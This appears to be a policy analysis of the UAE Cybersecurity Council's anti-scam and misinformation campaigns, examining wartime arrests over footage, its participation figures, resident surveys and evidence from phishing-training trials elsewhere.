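The Cybersecurity Council doesn't appear in either of WAM's announcements. Its reported work during the war was mostly technical. It held readiness exercises for government bodies on 16 March and issued more than 200 threat bulletins a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran 'weaponises ChatGPT' as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026). Its clearest contribution on misinformation was its 4 March statement.

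On the published evidence, the Council told people not to share fabricated media, and prosecutors and police handled enforcement. The Council may have done more that wasn't made public. Al Kuwaiti told the Arab Media Summit that AI tools can identify the people behind malicious accounts from their writing and posting habits, but nothing links those tools to the March arrests. The 2021 law also lets "competent authorities" order people to correct or remove false content. It defines these as the bodies concerned with electronic and cyber security, so the Council seems to qualify, although the law doesn't name it.

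### The dispute over genuine footage

The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom organisation, and more than 20 other signatories condemned the arrests in a joint statement, *Criminalizing Truth*. They argue that Gulf governments have written their cybercrime laws broadly enough to criminalise almost any documentation of an attack. In the UAE's case, they cite the ban on sharing content that contradicts official statements.

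The signatories apply a three-part test based on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a limit on free expression must be set out precisely in law, be necessary for a legitimate aim, and be proportionate to that aim. They say blanket bans on filming by civilians fail all three parts. They also argue that such bans leave victims without evidence of what happened to them, and that civilian footage has become increasingly important in war crimes cases. They want the release of everyone held solely for filming, sharing or commenting on the attacks, and an end to expedited courts that deny defendants normal protections. The UAE had not ratified the covenant as of 2025, so the test is easier to use as a standard for judging the country than as a treaty obligation.

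CPJ said in a separate report on the region, *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war risk becoming permanent* (2026), that the cases consistently involved punishment for routine journalism, such as filming events in public view.

The UAE's ambassador to Britain, Mansoor Abulhoul, defended the policy on BBC radio in April. "We were in a time of war, first and foremost," he said (The National, *Curbing online clips of Iranian attacks necessary in 'time of war'*). He argued that footage could end up with Iran's propaganda machine, and that even "well-meaning imagery" could do harm. He said the government's priority was to protect people and give them accurate information. By The National's count, air defences had intercepted 537 ballistic missiles and 2,256 drones, and the attacks had killed ten civilians, two members of the armed forces and a Moroccan contractor.

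The ambassador's argument is strongest for footage of interceptions and impacts posted within minutes, which could show an attacker what got through and where the defences are. That danger depends on the footage being accurate. The argument would support a narrow, temporary ban on posting certain military details, and I think the joint statement dismisses such restrictions too quickly. But the argument gives much less support to prosecuting people for misinformation over real videos, or to punishing someone for filming damage the whole street can see. The sound effects added to some of the clips are a better reason for a misinformation charge, but WAM's account of the first ten arrests doesn't mention any.

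### Does it help to check official sources?

Checking with official sources helps a great deal when someone wants to know whether an official said something. If a video shows a minister recommending an investment, the ministry knows whether it is real and has good reason to say so. The November advice to verify material linked to public figures and national institutions suits cases like this.

Official information is less reliable for confirming whether something happened, because the government may not know yet or may have reasons to say little. Ali reports in *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* that Mohammed Saeed Al Shehhi, Secretary-General of the National Media Authority, acknowledged in November 2026 that people speculate when official sources are slow. Al Shehhi also said that official teams had published updates in several languages within minutes of incidents.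 Where that is true, people don't have to wait long for an announcement.

On Thursday 16 July 2026, during renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, Reuters quoted witnesses who had heard booms in downtown Dubai. Arab News (2026) reported that the Dubai Media Office then called the story false, told the public to rely only on official sources, and threatened action against outlets that publish false or unverified news. Reuters withdrew the story and expressed regret, according to The Baron's *Reuters withdraws story on explosions in Dubai* (2026). Xinhua's *UAE widens probe into false Dubai explosion report* (2026) quotes Reuters as explaining that it couldn't immediately tell where the sounds came from or what they meant, and hadn't said so in the story.

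Reuters admitted poor reporting but didn't say that the witnesses had heard nothing. Prosecutors questioned the reporter anyway and summoned those who had approved the story. The Attorney-General said that the withdrawal and apology would not stop the investigation, according to WAM's report in Aletihad, *Public Prosecution expands investigation into publication of false information* (2026).

The denial came after the report, so a resident who heard a boom and immediately looked for an official explanation might have found nothing. After the denial, a resident who posted "I heard it too" would have been contradicting an official announcement, which is a separate offence under Article 52. Residents could have learned from the official account what was safe to post, but not what the noise was. The law also makes it risky for other witnesses to say what they heard, and anyone trying to check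 the official version would need their accounts.

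## Is there evidence that the campaigns reached people or changed what they do?

Some evidence suggests that the campaigns reached people, but nearly all of it comes from the organisers. There is no published evidence that they changed what people do or reduced losses to fraud. A search of the Council's project entries at the ITU, announcements by the General Women's Union and the Abu Dhabi Media Office, WAM's reports, and surveys of UAE residents found no evaluation. Trials in other countries suggest that warnings can have a small, temporary benefit.

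A campaign can succeed at five stages, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. With the advice to hang up on a suspicious call and ring the relative back, people might see it (exposure), remember it a week later (recall), be able to explain what to do (knowledge), follow it when a crying voice asks for 20,000 dirhams (behaviour), and lose less money as a result (reduced losses). Al Kuwaiti's stated aim is to change behaviour. In *People are first line of defence against cyber attacks* (Ghanem, 2025), he said people "need to think twice" before they open an email or click a link. But the official figures almost all measure exposure.

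### The participation figures

| Activity | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Pulse for Women and Family, first cohort | 50,000 people | More than 115,000 |
| Second cohort (129 trainees, 150 sessions) | 300,000 people during 2024 | None in the graduation announcement |
| One-day Minecraft event for schools | Over 120,000 students | Over 120,000 students |
| X50 Strategy, announced in June 2025 | 25 million people in five years | Not yet due |

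The 115,000 figure comes from Saloma Al Breiki, who leads the General Women's Union's Cyber Pulse team, in a statement to WAM that LatestLY carried in May 2024. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *2nd Cyber Pulse Initiative for Women and Family launches in Abu Dhabi* describes the 115,000 as "beneficiaries of the workshops and awareness brochures", so someone who received a brochure counts the same as someone who attended a workshop. If the 50 women who started training in 2022 did all of the outreach, they reached about 2,300 people each, which is much more plausible for brochures than for workshops. Neither announcement gives separate figures for the two.

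The second cohort's target of reaching 300,000 people through 150 sessions raises the same problem. It requires an average of 2,000 people per session, which would take large halls, online broadcasts or many brochures. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's graduation announcement, which Aletihad reported on 4 June 2025, doesn't say whether the trainees met the target.

At that graduation the organisers launched the X50 Strategy, which is meant to multiply the programme's impact by 50 and reach 25 million beneficiaries, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. That implies a starting point of 500,000, but the first cohort's result and the second cohort's target add up to only 415,000. The second cohort may have beaten its target, or the organisers may have counted other activities or chosen a round number.

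The 25 million target is also more than twice the UAE's population, which was 11,294,243 in 2024 according to official statistics in GLMM's *Total population residing in the UAE and demographic growth rates*. The count must therefore include people abroad or the same people more than once, and probably includes both. The Union was already planning in 2024 to extend the programme to other Arab countries, and its new academy is open to trainees from abroad. The target may be achievable, but reaching it wouldn't show how many UAE residents had learned anything.

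The same ambiguity affects the figure for the women's courses that preceded Cyber Pulse. In 2022, Al Khaleej reported a total of more than 7,500, using an Arabic word that in print can mean either a woman who took part or a single instance of taking part.

HiDubai Focus' *UAE Cyber Security Council Launches Cyber Defense Day*, published before the Minecraft event, said it would bring together over 120,000 students in grades 5 to 8. The Council's later ITU entry for its youth programme reports participation from "over 120,000 students" and more than 520 teachers. Turnout could have matched the plan that closely, but the number may instead be the total enrolment of the schools that signed up. Even if every child logged in, the figure measures only exposure, though a game that children have to play is better exposure than a post in a feed. A quiz before and after the game would have been an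 easy way to measure what they learned, but the entry gives no scores.

Guinness World Records, an outside body, has counted attendance at one Council event. Its *Most people in a gamified cybersecurity training* lists 272 people at a session in Dubai in May 2025. The record was one of 11 the Council attempted during that year's GISEC conference.

### What the 2023 prize shows

The UAE Cyber Pulse project won a prize in 2023 from the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN forum. The winning entry at the ITU gives a number for only one activity, a workshop for 50 women. It describes the project as "regularly monitored and evaluated" but reports no findings. The youth programme's entry also mentions monitoring but gives no results.

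The prize is reasonable evidence that the contest's organisers valued the design, in which each trainee goes on to teach others. The entry contains no data that would show whether those others learned anything, so the prize isn't evidence either way. If the Council has evaluations, publishing them would settle much of that question.

### Who sees the weekly posts?

The weekly Cyber Pulse messages don't even have an official participation figure. WAM's reports on them include the advice and the campaign's aims, but not how many people viewed or shared the posts. Anyone could collect the public counts of likes and shares from the Council's accounts. These would be useful, but they wouldn't separate worried members of the public from people selling cybersecurity products, and people who follow a government cybersecurity account are probably already more careful than average.

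Newspapers extend the audience by an unknown amount and affect which languages the warnings appear in. GLMM notes that official population statistics have no published breakdown by nationality, but the encyclopedia article *Demographics of the United Arab Emirates* puts foreigners at 88.5 percent of the population in 2024, with Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis among the largest groups. The published warnings are in Arabic and English. The Filipino Times reported one of them to Filipino residents in *Nearly 40% of UAE social media users report privacy breaches*, but in English. A construction worker who reads mainly Bengali or Urdu may never see the advice in a form he can use, and no published figure shows how many such residents the campaign reaches.

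### Surveys of residents

Several surveys have asked UAE residents about scams and fake content. The published findings don't include whether respondents had seen a Council message, so they can't show that the campaigns had any effect. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell security or fraud-prevention products and benefit from alarming results.

The most useful evidence is *Scams Hit UAE Residents Every Three Days on Average, New Research Finds*, which the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit, published with the security company Trend Micro in January 2026. Of the 1,000 residents surveyed, 96 percent said they take at least one step to check whether an offer is legitimate. One in three said they had lost money to a scam in the past year.

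These two findings are more consistent than they seem. The common checks included seeing whether an email came from a free provider and searching for reviews on other websites. A criminal can get past both with a cheap domain and some fake reviews, so people's reports that they check are weak evidence of safe behaviour unless the survey also records how they check.

GASA credits "ongoing national efforts" for the high level of awareness, but its published findings include no test of that claim. GASA's managing director, Jorij Abraham, said the results show that "awareness alone is not enough".

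GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) reported that 23 percent of adults across 42 markets had lost money to scams in a year. The UAE's higher figure doesn't show that the Council's campaign has failed. Residents may attract more scammers because they shop online a lot and send money abroad, and their losses might have been even higher without the warnings. According to GASA and Feedzai's *Global State of Scams*, the global survey was online and used quotas for age, gender and region. These quotas don't guarantee a representative mix of nationalities or languages.

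LSEG Risk Intelligence's *The trust gap in EMEA* surveyed 500 adults in the UAE in November and December 2025. Of the seven countries surveyed, the UAE had the highest share of respondents who said a financial scam had targeted them in the past two years, at 39 percent. Yet 82 percent felt very or somewhat educated about protecting themselves, compared with 77 percent across all seven countries, though this measures their confidence rather than their knowledge.

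LSEG's figures for losses are inconsistent. A table gives 64 percent as the share of targeted people in the UAE who lost money, but according to the text, that figure includes people who only know someone who did, and 52 percent lost money themselves. Depending on which is right, between 20 and 25 percent of all UAE respondents lost money over two years. GASA found that a third had lost money in just one year. These estimates are too far apart for either survey to be a firm baseline for measuring progress.

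LSEG asked people where they get their information about scams, which comes close to measuring exposure. In the UK, 29 percent mentioned government or regulatory bodies, as did 19 percent in Germany. The UAE chapter doesn't report the answers to this question.

Other surveys add detail but have weaker published methods:

- **Deepfakes:** In June and July 2026, 77 percent of respondents thought they could identify fake content and 69.7 percent said they always or often verify news, according to TRENDS Group's *85% of People Exposed to Fake Content, 88% Trust Official Accounts*. Only 3.4 percent turn first to a fact-checking platform. The announcement gives no sample size.
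- **Overconfidence:** A Visa study found that 61 percent claimed to be savvy enough to avoid scams, while 90 percent were likely to disregard warning signs (TRENDS MENA's *Over-confidence leaves UAE consumers prone to online frauds*).
- **Scam encounters:** A survey by the security company Kaspersky put the share who had met an online scam or attempt in the past 12 months at 44 percent (Security MEA's *44% of UAE Residents Faced an Online Scam in the Past Year*), far below the 70 percent in GASA's study.
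- **Trust in AI news:** YouGov's *MENA AI In Media Report* (2025) found that 33 percent of 1,000 UAE residents trusted AI-generated news more than news by humans, and 32 percent trusted it less. The fieldwork ended in January 2025, before the recent run of AI warnings, so repeating the question would at least show whether attitudes have moved.

Respondents' confidence in the TRENDS survey is hard to reconcile with the listening experiments on cloned voices, in which people did only slightly better than chance. That confidence might even be a bad sign, since people who trust their own judgment have less reason to check other sources.

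Zawya's *2024 State of Scams in UAE survey reveals 65% scam awareness* reports an older survey of 1,964 people, of whom 59 percent had university degrees and another 24 percent had postgraduate degrees. A sample that educated is a poor guide to the population, and any difference from the January 2026 results could come from who answered rather than from a change over time.

Official records of fraud losses would be stronger evidence than any of these, but the campaign's published messages don't include any. The number of complaints would be a poor substitute because the Council asks people to report scams, so a successful campaign could raise complaints even while fraud was falling. In GASA's survey, 79 percent of those who had experienced a scam said they had reported at least one, and half of those who reported said that nothing happened or that they didn't know the outcome. Clearer follow-up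 on reports might do more to keep people reporting than another reminder.

### The 40 percent claim

On 22 February 2026 the Council warned that around 40 percent of users had experienced privacy violations after oversharing on social media. WAM's text, in Sharjah 24's *Cybersecurity Council* (2026), doesn't identify the service or country involved, who collected the data, or any survey behind the figure.

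The claim became more specific as it spread. Rasheed's *Oversharing online?* in Gulf News narrowed the users to "social media users in the United Arab Emirates", and The Filipino Times used the same phrase. Gulf News' *UAE Cybersecurity Council warns of rising digital identity theft risks* says 40 percent of UAE users "experienced hacking", which is different from a loss of privacy. A woman can lose privacy without being hacked, for example when a stranger copies her holiday photos.

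The reporters may have had more information than WAM published, but their articles don't include any. In Britain, Action Fraud publicised a similar figure from a survey of 2,000 adults for the campaign group Get Safe Online, in which 39 percent reported experiencing fraud because of oversharing. Nothing connects that survey to the Council's figure, and the resemblance could easily be a coincidence. Until the Council names its source, the 40 percent figure can't be used as a statistic about the UAE or as a baseline for the campaign.

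### Why the daily attack counts don't help

The Council's best-known numbers are its counts of cyberattacks. Khaleej Times reported in March 2026 that the daily total had tripled to 600,000, which implies an earlier level of about 200,000. In August, Al Kuwaiti said the UAE blocks about 600,000 attacks a day, according to Ata's *600,000 attacks a day*. The article converts this to 416 attacks every second, but 416 is the rate per minute, and the rate per second is about seven. In October, Rasheed's *UAE faces over 800,000 cyberattacks daily* repeated a figure the Council had announced in May.

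Even if these counts were perfectly accurate, they couldn't be used to judge a public campaign. They measure attempted attacks, and attackers don't stop trying because residents have learned to check links. The totals also mix phishing with attacks that don't depend on anyone's caution, such as floods of traffic and the use of unknown software flaws. They rise during a war and when detection equipment improves. They also include phishing emails that were blocked before they arrived, which don't test anyone's judgement. Judging a campaign requires a count of the attacks that got through and reached a person.

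### What trials elsewhere have found

Researchers can test a warning by giving it to a random group of people and comparing them with the rest. The largest such trials of phishing training took place at work. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who were trained after falling for a fake email had a failure rate on later tests only about 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received no such training. Whether employees had recently taken the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent very little time on the training material, which probably explains much of the weak effect.

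*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022), a 15-month study at a large company, found that this sort of training did not make employees more resistant to phishing and may have made some of them more vulnerable. But employees' reports of suspicious emails helped the company spot new attacks quickly, which supports the Council's advice to report scams, provided someone acts on the reports.

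More thorough teaching can work, but the effect wears off. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer et al., 2020) followed 409 employees of a German public body. The employees were better at telling phishing from real emails immediately after a training programme and four months later, but not after six months. Reminders that used videos or interactive examples restored the improvement for at least another six months. This is a reason to repeat campaign messages, although those employees had already taken a proper course, while most of the Council's audience has only the reminders.

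Scam phone calls are closer to the Council's concerns. In *Forewarning reduces fraud susceptibility in vulnerable consumers*, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) warned people who had already been fraud victims, then had a former telemarketer ring them two or four weeks later with a mock scam. Warnings about the same scam and about a different one both made people less likely to accept. The same-scam warning led to more outright refusals, but its effect faded over those weeks, while the other warning's effect did not. If this holds more widely, the Council should focus more on repeating one general habit, such as hanging up and calling back, than on describing each new trick.

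For misinformation, the nearest equivalent to a Cyber Pulse post is a short advert. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users brief videos about manipulation techniques. Within a day, viewers were about 5 percent better than a control group at recognising the techniques. The YouTube test didn't check whether they also shared fewer falsehoods.

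In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated videos and made them more likely to dismiss real ones. The Council's advice to check with a trusted source is safer than a warning alone because it gives people a way to resolve their doubt, at least once such a source has commented.

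Weekly social media posts probably have less effect than these results suggest, because the researchers made sure that their subjects received the message. Suppose a Cyber Pulse post reaches one adult in ten and makes those who see it 5 percentage points more likely to ring back. Across the whole population, that is an improvement of half a point, or tens of thousands of people among several million adults, which could be well worth the cost of a post. But a survey of 1,000 residents has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would almost certainly miss the change.

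A bank could test whether the Council's advice changes what people do by sending it to a random half of its customers and comparing fraud losses in the two halves over the next six months. This would measure behaviour and money directly, with hundreds of thousands of people and no questionnaire.
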